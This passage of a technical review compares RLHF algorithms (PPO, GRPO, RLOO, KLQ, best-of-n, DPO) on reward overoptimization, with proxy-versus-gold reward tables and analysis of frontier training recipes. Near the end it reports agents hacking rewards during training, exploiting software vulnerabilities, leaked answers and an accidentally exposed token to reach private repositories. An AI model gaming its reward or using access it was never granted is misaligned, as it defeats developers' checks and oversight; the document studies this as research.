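On TL;DR, the best GRPO run reached 73 percent of the theoretical limit and the best PPO run reached 55 percent. On BeaverTails, they reached 77 and 75 percent. PPO's settings mattered more than the choice between PPO and GRPO. The best runs of the two algorithms differed by 0.068 on TL;DR and 0.033 on BeaverTails, while the best and worst PPO runs differed by 0.203 and 1.166. The differences between the two algorithms' medians, 0.108 and 0.368, were also smaller than the spread among PPO runs.

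Some pairs of PPO runs in the sweep differ in only one listed setting.

| Task | Setting changed | Other settings of note | Largest gain, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ | λ = 0.05, one pass per batch | 0.918 → 1.908 |
| BeaverTails | Learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ | λ = 0.02, two passes | 1.411 → 1.698 |
| BeaverTails | Learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ | λ = 0.01, two passes | 1.810 → 1.544 |
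| BeaverTails | Passes per batch, 1 to 2 | λ = 0.05, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 1.908 → 1.924 |
| BeaverTails | Passes per batch, 1 to 2 | λ = 0.02, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 2.084 → 1.698 |
| TL;DR | Learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | λ = 0.007, four passes | 0.163 → 0.212 |
| TL;DR | Batch size, 64 to 128 | λ = 0.007, four passes | 0.163 → 0.167 |
| TL;DR | λ, 0.007 to 0.005 | Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶, four passes | 0.163 → 0.011 |

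Lowering the learning rate had no consistent effect, doubling the gain in one pair of runs and reducing it in another. The last row looks more like a failed run than a smooth effect of λ. All three TL;DR runs with λ at 0.005 or below gained almost nothing.

Repeated runs give some idea of how much these results vary by chance. Five GRPO runs on TL;DR with identical listed settings had largest gains ranging from 0.249 to 0.277. That spread is less than half of GRPO's lead over PPO on this task, so the lead is probably not just chance. On BeaverTails, two GRPO runs with identical listed settings reached 2.104 and 1.909. That difference is six times the gap between the best PPO run and the best GRPO run, so the BeaverTails results do not support a ranking.

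Even on TL;DR, GRPO's lead may come from other settings that changed along with the algorithm. Most PPO runs there used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 64, while the GRPO runs all used a batch size of 128 and, with one exception, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. On BeaverTails, no PPO run shared a learning rate or batch size with any GRPO run. The PPO runs also varied the number of passes per batch and a setting labeled T, probably the sampling temperature, while the GRPO runs varied the number of answers per prompt. Using the same λ would not make the penalties equal either, because standard GRPO rescales rewards and estimates the KL term differently.

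The two PPO runs with the highest gains on TL;DR were so noisy that Monteiro Paes and colleagues left them out of their main comparison. The best remaining run reached a gain of 0.187, so PPO looks worse in the main plot than in the full sweep. A run's largest gain also depends on the KL distance it reaches. A run that levels off at 4 nats can have a low maximum even if it lies on the same curve as a run that continues to 9. The main plot avoids this problem by showing reward at each KL distance, and both algorithms stay well below the limit at every distance shown.

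Monteiro Paes and colleagues see this gap as a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods. The GRPO runs on BeaverTails give this some support. Nine of the 13 had gains between 2.03 and 2.12, although λ varied nearly sevenfold among them, and using 64 answers per prompt instead of 16 raised the gain only from 2.066 to 2.083. Tuning these two settings therefore did not close the gap. Dividing by the group's standard deviation could be part of the cause, but not all of it, because PPO does not do this and fell short by about as much.

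All these numbers are proxy rewards, because the same reward model trained and scored the policies, so the sweep does not directly measure α and β. GRPO's higher proxy reward on TL;DR could reflect better summaries or more successful exploitation of the reward model. In the three-answer example, REINFORCE reached a lower proxy reward than the exact solution at about the same KL distance, but a much higher gold reward.

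### A different update with nearly the same curve

The comparison in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* controls the training recipe more tightly. Its algorithm, KLQ, starts from the exact solution, in which an answer's reward equals λ log(π/π₀) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. KLQ applies the same idea to each token, predicting the value of writing it as λ log(π/π₀) + V, where V is a value function. It trains this sum to match estimates of the remaining reward minus the KL penalty. Because the sum includes π, training it also updates the policy, so KLQ needs no policy gradient or clipping.

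The paper proves that, if each round of training fits its targets fully, KLQ makes the same updates as a modified PPO that replaces clipping with a KL penalty toward the previous policy. The strength of that penalty is zero at the setting used in all the experiments. KLQ and PPO also used the same value of g, number of passes per batch and learning rate, so the comparison mainly tests whether PPO's update rule affects the curve.

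The choice of algorithm apparently had little effect on the proxy curve. On both summarization and dialogue, 1-billion-parameter Pythia models reached similar final proxy rewards at each KL distance, and the researchers attribute most of the differences to noise. Each run trained on 75,000 answers. The plotted curves are smoothed and do not rise steadily, so a modest difference between the algorithms could have gone unnoticed.

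The learning-rate test varied the rate around a default of 1.41 × 10⁻⁵, which others had tuned for PPO. The default worked well for both algorithms on both tasks, and KLQ seemed, if anything, less sensitive than PPO to changes in the rate. But the test plots reward, net of the KL penalty, against training progress, not KL distance, so we can't tell whether a poor learning rate reduced the reward at a given KL distance or only slowed training.

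GPT-4o mini nevertheless preferred KLQ's answers to PPO's at every λ tested. If that preference is real, two algorithms can have nearly the same proxy curve but different true quality, which would make proxy curves a poor guide to α and β. But the evidence is thin, because the comparison used only 32 prompts per task, each judged with the answers in both orders, for a total of 64 queries at each λ. The two orders are not independent tests, and with 32 independent prompts the standard error of a win rate near 50 percent is about 9 points. The same prompts were also reused at every λ, so the consistent preference across λ is weaker evidence than it looks.

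For summarization, this study and the one by Monteiro Paes and colleagues used the same public reward model and started from Pythia-1B models fine-tuned on TL;DR, so putting PPO, GRPO and KLQ on one plot, with a separate gold model, would need little new infrastructure.

### REINFORCE and RLOO against PPO

The case for simpler algorithms began with *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al.), which argued that PPO's protections against noisy updates were designed for policies that start from random weights. A language model already trained on demonstrations puts most of its probability on a few next tokens. In the paper's Llama model, at positions after the first, the most likely token had about 60 percent of the probability and the top 16 had more than 90 percent. Noise should therefore be less of a danger, so accepting bias to reduce it is a bad trade.

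The experiments used TL;DR and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue (HH). For each combination of dataset and base model, all the algorithms shared one reward model. GPT-4 compared the answers with references from each dataset. "Vanilla policy gradient" is PPO without clipping and with g = 1, so it keeps the value network.

| Win rate (%) | TL;DR, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Llama-7B |
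|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

Most of the improvement over PPO on Llama came from removing clipping and the bias in the advantage estimate. Replacing the value network with a running average added only 0.3 to 3 points. RLOO improved on that by another 3.5 to 10 points, though it generated more answers for the same number of training steps.

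On HH with Llama, the final policies' answers averaged 16.5 tokens for PPO, 47 for REINFORCE and 61 for RLOO with four samples. Language model judges tend to favor longer answers, so length may account for part of the 32-point gap in win rate between PPO and RLOO. Tuning may also have contributed, since PPO's learning rate was chosen from just two values and the sweep by Monteiro Paes and colleagues shows how much PPO can depend on such settings.

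None of this shows whether the curves differ, because Ahmadian and colleagues did not plot PPO and REINFORCE against KL distance. They compared the checkpoints with the highest test reward, which may lie at very different KL distances from the starting model. They explicitly leave the study of overoptimization to future work.

Ahmadian and colleagues' test of sensitivity to λ, the weight of the KL penalty, comes closer to answering this question, but it compares RLOO with RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on only the best of several sampled answers. At λ = 0.1, the two methods reached the same KL distance on HH, and RLOO had the higher proxy reward. At 0.25 and above, RAFT had a lower reward and a larger KL distance than RLOO. In their explanation, a strong penalty can change which answer ranks best, and RAFT trains only on that answer, while RLOO uses all of them. So two algorithms with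 the same reward model and the same λ can trace different proxy curves, at least when one of them discards most of its samples.

### Reward per unit of KL distance

Hu and colleagues claim that their method, REINFORCE++, gains more reward per unit of KL distance than GRPO. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts, using a reward model trained on about 700,000 human preferences. GRPO's reward rose quickly, but so did its KL distance. REINFORCE++ gained reward more steadily and stayed much closer to the starting policy. Hu and colleagues interpret GRPO's rapid KL growth as a sign that it was hacking the reward model.

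The judged results don't support the interpretation that GRPO exploited the reward model to a harmful degree, which should have lowered its score. On Chat-Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 and GRPO 46.8, ahead of RLOO at 44.6. GRPO's answers were only 3 percent longer. It seems more likely that GRPO's extra KL distance simply didn't improve quality, although one final score per algorithm can't show whether the two algorithms' gold scores peak at the same height.

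Comparing efficiency at the same training step is also misleading when the runs are at different KL distances. If reward grows in proportion to d, a run at four times the KL distance has twice the reward and half the reward per nat. GRPO could therefore look less efficient only because it was further along the same curve.

Besides normalization, the two runs differed in sampling and in how they applied the KL penalty. REINFORCE++ drew one answer per prompt, while GRPO drew four. REINFORCE++ also subtracted the KL penalty from the reward before dividing by the batch's standard deviation, so the division left the balance between reward and penalty unchanged. GRPO divides only the reward, so when the standard deviation within groups is below 1, the reward grows relative to the penalty and the policy can move further at the same λ.

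Hu and colleagues also trained on just 30 competition mathematics problems. GRPO solved 95 percent of them but none of a later year's problems on the first attempt. REINFORCE++ solved 71 percent of the training problems and 2.5 percent of the later ones. The reward came from checking answers, so GRPO was memorizing the training problems, not exploiting a reward model. GRPO had also progressed further on the training set, which leaves the same ambiguity as the KL comparison. Hu and colleagues cite a much larger test by another group, which used 16,000 GPU-hours of training. In that test, batch normalization did only slightly better than GRPO's group normalization.

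## Do best-of-n and direct preference methods give the same curve?

Best-of-n and direct preference methods do not give the same curve. They differ more from PPO than GRPO or REINFORCE do. In experiments that compare such different optimizers using the same gold evaluator, the gold score peaks at different heights as well as different positions.

Best-of-n has no learning rate, penalty or minibatches. Its only setting is n, the number of draws, so its curve depends on nothing except the proxy, the gold evaluator, the starting policy and the prompts. Its KL distance also follows from a formula. Rank all possible answers to a prompt by proxy reward, and write an answer's position as a number u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere, while the best of n draws lands at u with density n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of this density over winning answers is

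KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, the formula gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. Doubling n adds only about 0.7 nats, so a KL distance of 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion draws per prompt. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. If the starting policy often repeats the same answer, the true distance is smaller.

### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n and reinforcement learning with the same starting policy, proxy reward models and gold reward model. Reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to decline from it. They suggest that best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

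Best-of-n also uses KL distance efficiently. If proxy rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, at a KL distance of 5.91 nats. No policy at that distance can average more than 3.44, so best-of-n gets 94 percent of the possible gain. In the sweep by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the best PPO run on summarization got 55 percent. If reward grows in proportion to d, the square root of KL distance, a method that gets 55 percent of the possible gain needs 3.3 times as much KL distance to match one that gets all of it.

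Gao and colleagues needed different formulas for the two methods, d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning. A constant rate of waste would not explain this difference, because it would stretch the best-of-n curve sideways without changing its form. The table shows gold reward under each formula as a percentage of its peak, at multiples of the d where that peak occurs. These percentages are the same for any positive α and β.

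| d relative to the peak | KL distance relative to the peak | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 44% | 60% |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |

At four times the peak's KL distance, best-of-n would lose its whole gain, while reinforcement learning would lose only 39 percent. The best-of-n formula is better tested at large distances than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it from data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it on new data up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

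The fitted coefficients have different meanings in the two formulas, so their values aren't comparable. For example, α is the curve's initial slope only in the best-of-n formula.

The effect of the reward model on the coefficients also depends on the optimizer. With reinforcement learning, α stayed constant across proxy sizes, while with best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly with proxy size. Theory suggests that α does depend on proxy size, because the early slope of an exact run is proportional to the correlation between proxy and gold reward, which should be higher for better proxies. The constant α may partly reflect the reinforcement learning formula, which is least reliable at small distances.

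Reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n, so the two methods must have produced different behavior. The comparison is fair only for proxies whose best-of-n curve peaked within the range of n that Gao and colleagues sampled.

The three-answer example gives the same ordering. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, so the size of the exploit's lead doesn't matter, and at small n the exploit is seldom among the draws. Gold reward peaks at 0.84 when n = 6, compared with 0.62 for the exact solutions and about 0.99 for REINFORCE. By n = 100, best-of-n usually picks the exploit, and gold reward is −0.27. Because of ties, the true KL distance at n = 6 is 0.72 nats, rather than the 0.96 given by the formula. The ordering depends on the exploit being rare, so the example illustrates how reinforcement learning can peak higher but doesn't prove that it generally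 will.

### Reweighting samples without training

Aouad and colleagues tested whether their result about preference data holds for more than one optimizer. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled up to 300,000 pairs. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, varying M from 600 upward. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that optimization reached on 128 new prompts, and they fitted a + b√log M to these peaks.

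One optimizer was best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws. The other reweighted 8,192 stored answers per prompt by exp(r/λ), which approximates the exact solution. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gold reward that the formula explains.

| Proxy and labels | Best-of-n | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.947 |
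| 1.7 billion, exact labels | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion, exact labels | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The close agreement doesn't show that the curve is robust to the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm, because neither optimizer changes the policy's weights. Both use the same proxy's scores to choose among answers that the starting policy has already written, so there is no gradient noise, stale data or learning rate to make them differ. A trained policy can also come to favor answers that the starting policy would write less than once in 8,192 attempts, and a proxy is most likely to fail on those answers. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training to future work.

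The fits also provide little information about α and β, because they relate peak height to the amount of data, not gold reward to KL distance. Even the √log M form is not firmly established for the smallest proxy. A straight line in log M fits almost as well with exact labels (0.990 for best-of-n) and slightly better with noisy ones. Between M = 600 and M = 300,000, √log M differs from a straight line in log M by at most about 4 percent of its range, so the two are hard to tell apart. With larger proxies and exact labels, √log M was more clearly the better fit.

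### Direct preference methods

Direct preference methods train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Let z = β_DPO·Δ, where Δ again measures how far training has shifted the policy toward the preferred answer. Three common methods differ only in the loss they apply to z.

| Method | Loss | Where the push on a pair ends |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(z) | Never, though it weakens |
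| IPO | (z − 1)² | At z = 1, and it reverses beyond that |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | At z = 1 |

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used all three methods, each with seven values of β_DPO, and evaluated four intermediate checkpoints and the final policy. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset, and the policies' win rates served as the gold reward.

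DPO, IPO and SLiC all overoptimized. In the runs with the weakest regularization, win rates peaked after about a quarter of one pass through the data and then fell while KL distance kept growing. IPO reached smaller KL distances at the same β_DPO and overoptimized less than DPO or SLiC, as expected from its loss. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately, whereas the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

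This strong effect of model size contrasts with the experiments by Gao and colleagues, who held the proxy reward model fixed and found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL distance. In a direct method, the policy also acts as the reward model, with an implicit reward of β_DPO·log(π/π₀), so a smaller policy may also mean a worse reward model.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, and the best-of-n formula is itself a quadratic in d, so these data don't show that the reinforcement learning form is better than the best-of-n form. Noise may be one reason, since with 256 prompts per evaluation, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3 points.

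Rafailov and colleagues plot their fitted curves but do not report α and β. Even if they did, the values would not be comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, who fit reward model scores rather than win rates, which must lie between 0 and 100 percent.

Direct methods can also fail because their loss depends only on the probabilities of answers in the dataset, a problem with no close counterpart in best-of-n. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and each wins one comparison against the other. DPO's loss is the same whether the policy gives each answer a probability of 50 percent or gives each 1 percent and puts 98 percent on an answer outside the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on a toy problem with a single comparison, and all three methods moved substantial probability to answers outside the data.

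### Fresh answers or a fixed dataset

In theory, direct methods and reinforcement learning should lead to the same policy, since DPO's loss comes from the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective. Song, Swamy and colleagues note that earlier work treated the two as equivalent because both start from the same preference data.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared offline and online training, using the IPO loss for both. The offline version trained on a fixed dataset. The online version drew new pairs of answers from the current policy, and a proxy preference model trained on the same dataset chose the better answer in each pair. An 11-billion-parameter gold model labeled the original data and evaluated the results, while the policies and the proxy had 770 million parameters.

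On all four datasets, online training generally had a higher gold win rate than offline training at the same KL distance, and it reached a higher peak. The gap in peaks was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for harmlessness and general chat. Tang and colleagues used one group of settings for online training but combined results from many learning rates, regularization strengths and run lengths for offline training. Offline training therefore mostly had the advantage in tuning, although the online settings came from earlier work that had tuned them extensively for summarization.

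To find the cause, the researchers saved all the answers and labels from an online run. Training on this data in its original order reproduced the online run. Training on it in shuffled order gave a gold curve hardly better than the one from the original fixed dataset, except on general chat, where it came close to the online curve. The loss, answers and labels were the same in both cases, so changing the order of the data was enough to change the curve. With shuffled data, the policy is trained early on answers that it would hardly ever write at that stage.

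Partial shuffling did no harm up to a point, but performance dropped considerably beyond it. This experiment measured gold reward, unlike the staleness experiments on mathematics problems, and its results suggest that mildly stale data may leave the gold curve unchanged, at least for this loss.

Training offline on better answers did not close the gap with online training. Tang and colleagues built a new offline dataset from answers by the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, but the policy trained on this dataset was only slightly better than the starting policy. Offline training worked better when each pair included at least one answer from the starting policy, probably because training then begins with answers that the policy is likely to write.

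How much the order of the training data matters also depends on the loss. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the winner of each pair, shuffled online data gave about the same curve as online training over the KL range that the runs covered. They also repeated the IPO experiments with 3-billion-parameter policies. These peaked higher than the smaller policies but at similar KL distances, so the early decline of small models in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments may not be general.

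Comparisons of final policies give a less consistent ranking. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) compared DPO with PPO, or with GRPO for the largest model, under one gold reward model.

| Win rate against reference answers (%) | Starting policy | DPO | PPO or GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 |
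| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 |

DPO won three of the six comparisons. In another experiment, which varied the amount of preference data, it beat the online methods when data were scarce but lost to them when data were plentiful. Only the first row averages several random seeds. On summarization, DPO got worse with longer training, so its scores come from runs of 100,000 samples, compared with 300,000 for PPO. The methods' final policies may also lie at very different KL distances, so the table doesn't contradict Tang and colleagues, but it does show that the method that does better at equal KL distance need not produce the better final policy.

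### Does another horizontal axis remove the differences?

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL distance to compare how much different algorithms have optimized. They note that KL distance can be wasted and that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behavior. They suggest proxy reward as an alternative because it is what the algorithms optimize.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL distance, but their curves still differ. Early on, reinforcement learning needs more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and later it peaks at a higher gold reward. Plotting against proxy reward also separates the curves from the λ sweep, which overlap when plotted against KL distance. The penalized runs had more proxy reward at a given KL distance, so their curves shift to the right.

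| Horizontal axis | Reinforcement learning and best-of-n | Reinforcement learning with different λ |
|---|---|---|
| KL distance | Far apart | Gold curves overlap |
| Proxy reward | Closer, with different peak heights | Gold curves separate |

Neither axis makes all the curves coincide, and if the difference in peak height is real, no other horizontal axis can. The same applies to the online and offline curves of Tang and colleagues. KL distance is the better axis for the λ sweep, where the gold curves already overlap. For comparing optimizers, both plots are useful because together they help distinguish wasted KL distance from different behavior.

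A good fit on some axis is also weak evidence that the axis is the right one. Rafailov and colleagues obtained similar hump-shaped curves when they replaced KL distance with an estimate of the reverse divergence, KL(π₀‖π). Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, used no KL divergence at all. Their direct method ignores a pair once the preferred answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the other's by a chosen cutoff. They trained 8- and 9-billion-parameter models with six cutoffs and replaced d in the reinforcement learning formula with the average margin between the two log-probabilities. They report that the formula still described the win rates accurately. A formula with two free coefficients can fit many single-peaked curves, so a good fit with a new method or axis doesn't mean that α and β have kept their meaning.

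Direct methods have no shared proxy reward to plot, because each policy defines its own implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that the accuracy of this reward on preference pairs had little or no relation to win rates among models of the same size. Plotting the methods on a common axis would require a proxy separate from the policies. Tang and colleagues' preference model could serve as one, because it was trained on the same comparisons as the offline policies and could score their answers too.

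## How do the recipes of frontier runs differ from the ones that were measured?

Frontier recipes differ from the measured ones most in the reward. Gao and colleagues, and most researchers after them, trained a policy against a single, fixed learned reward model. Developers of large models now combine automatic checks, rubrics and language model judges, and some change the judge or the starting policy during training. The algorithms differ less, although several published recipes omit the KL penalty.

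### What developers publish

*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives the most detailed recipe. For the largest model, the developers trained five experts with reinforcement learning, each with its own reward and settings. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *GLM-5* (2026) describe their rewards at length but give fewer numbers. A dash marks a setting that the developer does not appear to have disclosed.

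| Run | Algorithm | λ | Peak learning rate | Prompts per batch × samples per prompt | Steps | Sampling | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, knowledge work | GRPO variant | 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 × 32 | — | Asynchronous | Judge's graded score |
| K2-Horizon, tool use | GRPO variant | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 16 × 128 | 100 | Asynchronous | Automatic checks and a judge |
| K2-Horizon, search | GRPO variant | 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 64 × 32 | 40 | Asynchronous | Judge compares with known answer |
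| K2-Horizon, reasoning | GRPO variant | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 × 16 | — | Asynchronous | Automatic checks, with a judge for some problems |
| K2-Horizon, instructions | GRPO variant | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 128 × 8 | — | Asynchronous | Automatic checks and judged rubrics |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Group-relative | — | — | — | — | Asynchronous | Automatic checks, minus a length penalty |
| DeepSeek-V4 | GRPO | — | — | — | — | — | Automatic checks; the policy judges by rubric |
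| GLM-5, reasoning | GRPO variant | 0 | — | Batch size 32, 32 samples per prompt | — | On-policy | Pass or fail, from checks and judges |
| GLM-5, agents | Group-relative | 0 | — | — | — | Asynchronous | Automatic checks |
| GLM-5, general | — | — | — | — | — | — | Rules, learned reward models and judges |

DeepSeek kept the settings for V4 close to those of its earlier models but did not repeat the values.

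OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish settings like these for their leading models. *K2-Horizon* leaves even the parameter counts blank for GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 when it compares them with its largest model. The table may therefore omit the recipes of the strongest models. *Kimi K3* (2026), which introduces one of the largest open models, reports that this model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

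The K2-Horizon developers also released their training logs, code and intermediate checkpoints from every stage. Outside researchers could use these to compute KL distances and score the checkpoints with a separate evaluator, which would give a proxy–gold curve for a large run.

### Training without a KL penalty

Developers give different reasons for dropping the KL penalty. The GLM-5 team removed it from reasoning training to make the model improve faster. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a much smaller run on two GPUs, omitted it because the policy and the reference policy did not fit in memory together. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also leaves it out and notes that recent large open systems "have converged on omitting this term". None of these reasons concerns overoptimization. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026), a controlled comparison of training methods, kept the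 penalty, using GRPO with λ = 0.001.

Large runs, like the main runs of Gao and colleagues, set the KL penalty λ to zero. If the penalty only determines where a run stops, removing it leaves α and β unchanged. But without it, nothing in the objective limits KL distance, so something else has to end the run in time.

PPO's clipping still slowed the policy in Gao and colleagues' runs. The K2-Horizon recipe also lacks this clipping. It multiplies each token's update by the probability ratio ρ, capped at 2. If a token with a positive advantage has become 50 percent more probable, PPO with ε = 0.2 stops reinforcing it, whereas K2-Horizon multiplies its update by 1.5. The GLM-5 recipe keeps clipping for reasoning, with a looser upper limit of 0.28, but trains entirely on-policy. If that means one update per batch, the clipping has no effect.

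This leaves the learning rate and the number of steps as the main limits on how far the policy moves. Their effects can be mistaken for a property of the reward, as in the training of K2-Horizon's search expert. Its reward was flat after step 20, and the developers describe the final checkpoint as being on a plateau, which they connect with answers running into the context limit. However, they also cut the learning rate tenfold at step 20. If the warm-up was linear, the second half of the run accounted for only about 11 percent of the learning rate summed over all steps, so the reward may have flattened because the policy was changing more slowly.

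The high learning rate before step 20 could also have wasted KL distance. This waste depends on the ratio of the learning rate to the square root of the minibatch size. At peak learning rates, and assuming one update per batch, the ratio is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the tool-use expert and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the search expert. For Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment, it was probably between 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 4 × 10⁻⁸. The comparison is rough because the models and the lengths of their answers are very different, but it suggests that waste could differ more between the two experts, which the same developer trained, than between the tool-use expert and the 2022 experiment.

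A KL penalty also discourages changes that don't affect the reward. In an early Mellum2 run, the version of the model meant to answer directly began writing out its reasoning. A penalty would have discouraged this, though it might not have prevented it.

Some smaller experiments that measure gold reward have also dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds a bonus to the proxy reward in GRPO and uses no explicit KL penalty. This method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more pessimistic correction, based on the worst plausible reward model, reached only 0.79. In that benchmark, the choice of correction mattered much more than the choice between PPO and GRPO.

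### Pass-or-fail rewards need not produce a peak

Suppose an automatic check gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the starting policy passes with probability p. An exact run without a KL penalty raises the weight of every passing answer by the same factor. It ends when the policy writes only passing answers, in their original proportions, at a KL distance of

KL = −log p

The distance is 2.3 nats if the starting policy passes 10 percent of the time and 6.9 nats if it passes once in 1,000 attempts. With a learned reward model, the exact run continues until the policy writes only the top-scoring answer. If that answer has 400 tokens and the starting policy gives each token a 60 percent probability, the distance is 204 nats.

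A small penalty hardly changes the exact solution for a pass-or-fail reward. The odds of passing grow by a factor of exp(1/λ), which is about 485 million even at λ = 0.05. But in an actual run, the penalty can discourage drift, which could otherwise carry the policy well past −log p without raising the reward.

Now suppose 10 percent of the starting policy's answers are correct and another 1 percent are wrong but pass the check by mistake. An exact run keeps the two in a ratio of 10 to 1, so the true success rate climbs from 10 to 91 percent and never falls. Unlike in the three-answer example, no exploit can outscore a good answer, because all passing answers score the same. The fitted formula always turns downward when β is positive, so it has the wrong shape for an exact run on pass-or-fail rewards.

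Real training can still cause a decline. For instance, one exploit may work on thousands of prompts, so training reinforces it far more often than any particular correct answer. While training V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek's developers frequently saw agents try to hack the reward. Some agents exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities, and answers also leaked through package mirror services. In the K2-Horizon project, an access token accidentally let agents find task solutions in the developers' private repositories.

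These flaws were in the training environment, not in a reward model. Gao and colleagues found that β fell as the proxy reward model gained parameters, but a larger reward model would not fix flaws like these. When a developer fixes one, the proxy reward changes, so data from before and after the fix no longer belong on the same curve.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* shows that coding benchmark scores are still improving with more training steps. That fits the theory for pass-or-fail rewards, but the runs may also have stopped before a peak. Benchmarks that resemble the training tasks could also share some of those tasks' flaws.

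With graded rewards, the usual peak can return because an exploit can again outscore a good answer. K2-Horizon's knowledge-work expert learned from a judge's graded score, and its recipe kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which magnifies small differences between nearly tied answers. The GLM-5 recipe for agents and the Mellum2 and Aryabhata 2 recipes omit this division.

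### Several rewards in one run

For K2-Horizon's knowledge-work expert, "proxy reward" can mean either the task score or the task score minus penalties for malformed, invented or repeated tool calls. The developers optimized the score with penalties, which rose from 58.9 to 80.2 percent, while the task score rose from 69.3 to 80.3 percent. About half the gain in the optimized score therefore came from avoiding penalties.

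For the search expert, the reported gain depends on how answers that exceed the length limit are counted. Reward rose from 55.4 to 61.8 percent when they were excluded, but only from 47.6 to 47.9 percent when they were counted as zero. A curve fitted to the first pair of numbers would show an early gain, and hence a positive α, but with the second pair that gain nearly disappears.

The reward can also depend on an instruction in the prompt. In training V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek specified a reasoning effort b between 1 and 100 and subtracted

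min(C, k(b) · ℓ/L)

from the reward, where ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length and C caps the penalty. The coefficient k(b) shrinks exponentially as b increases. The same answer to the same question can therefore earn a different reward at each effort level, which gives one policy a whole family of proxies. DeepSeek-V4 has three reasoning modes with different length penalties, and Kimi K3's training also covers several effort levels.

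Other runs combine different kinds of judge. *Kimi K2* (2025) combined automatically checked rewards with rewards from the model's critique of its own answers against a rubric. GLM-5's general training used rewards from fixed rules, learned reward models and generative judges. According to *GLM-5*, learned reward models are easier to hack and generative judges are noisier. In Gao and colleagues' interpretation, learned reward models would have a higher β and generative judges a lower α.

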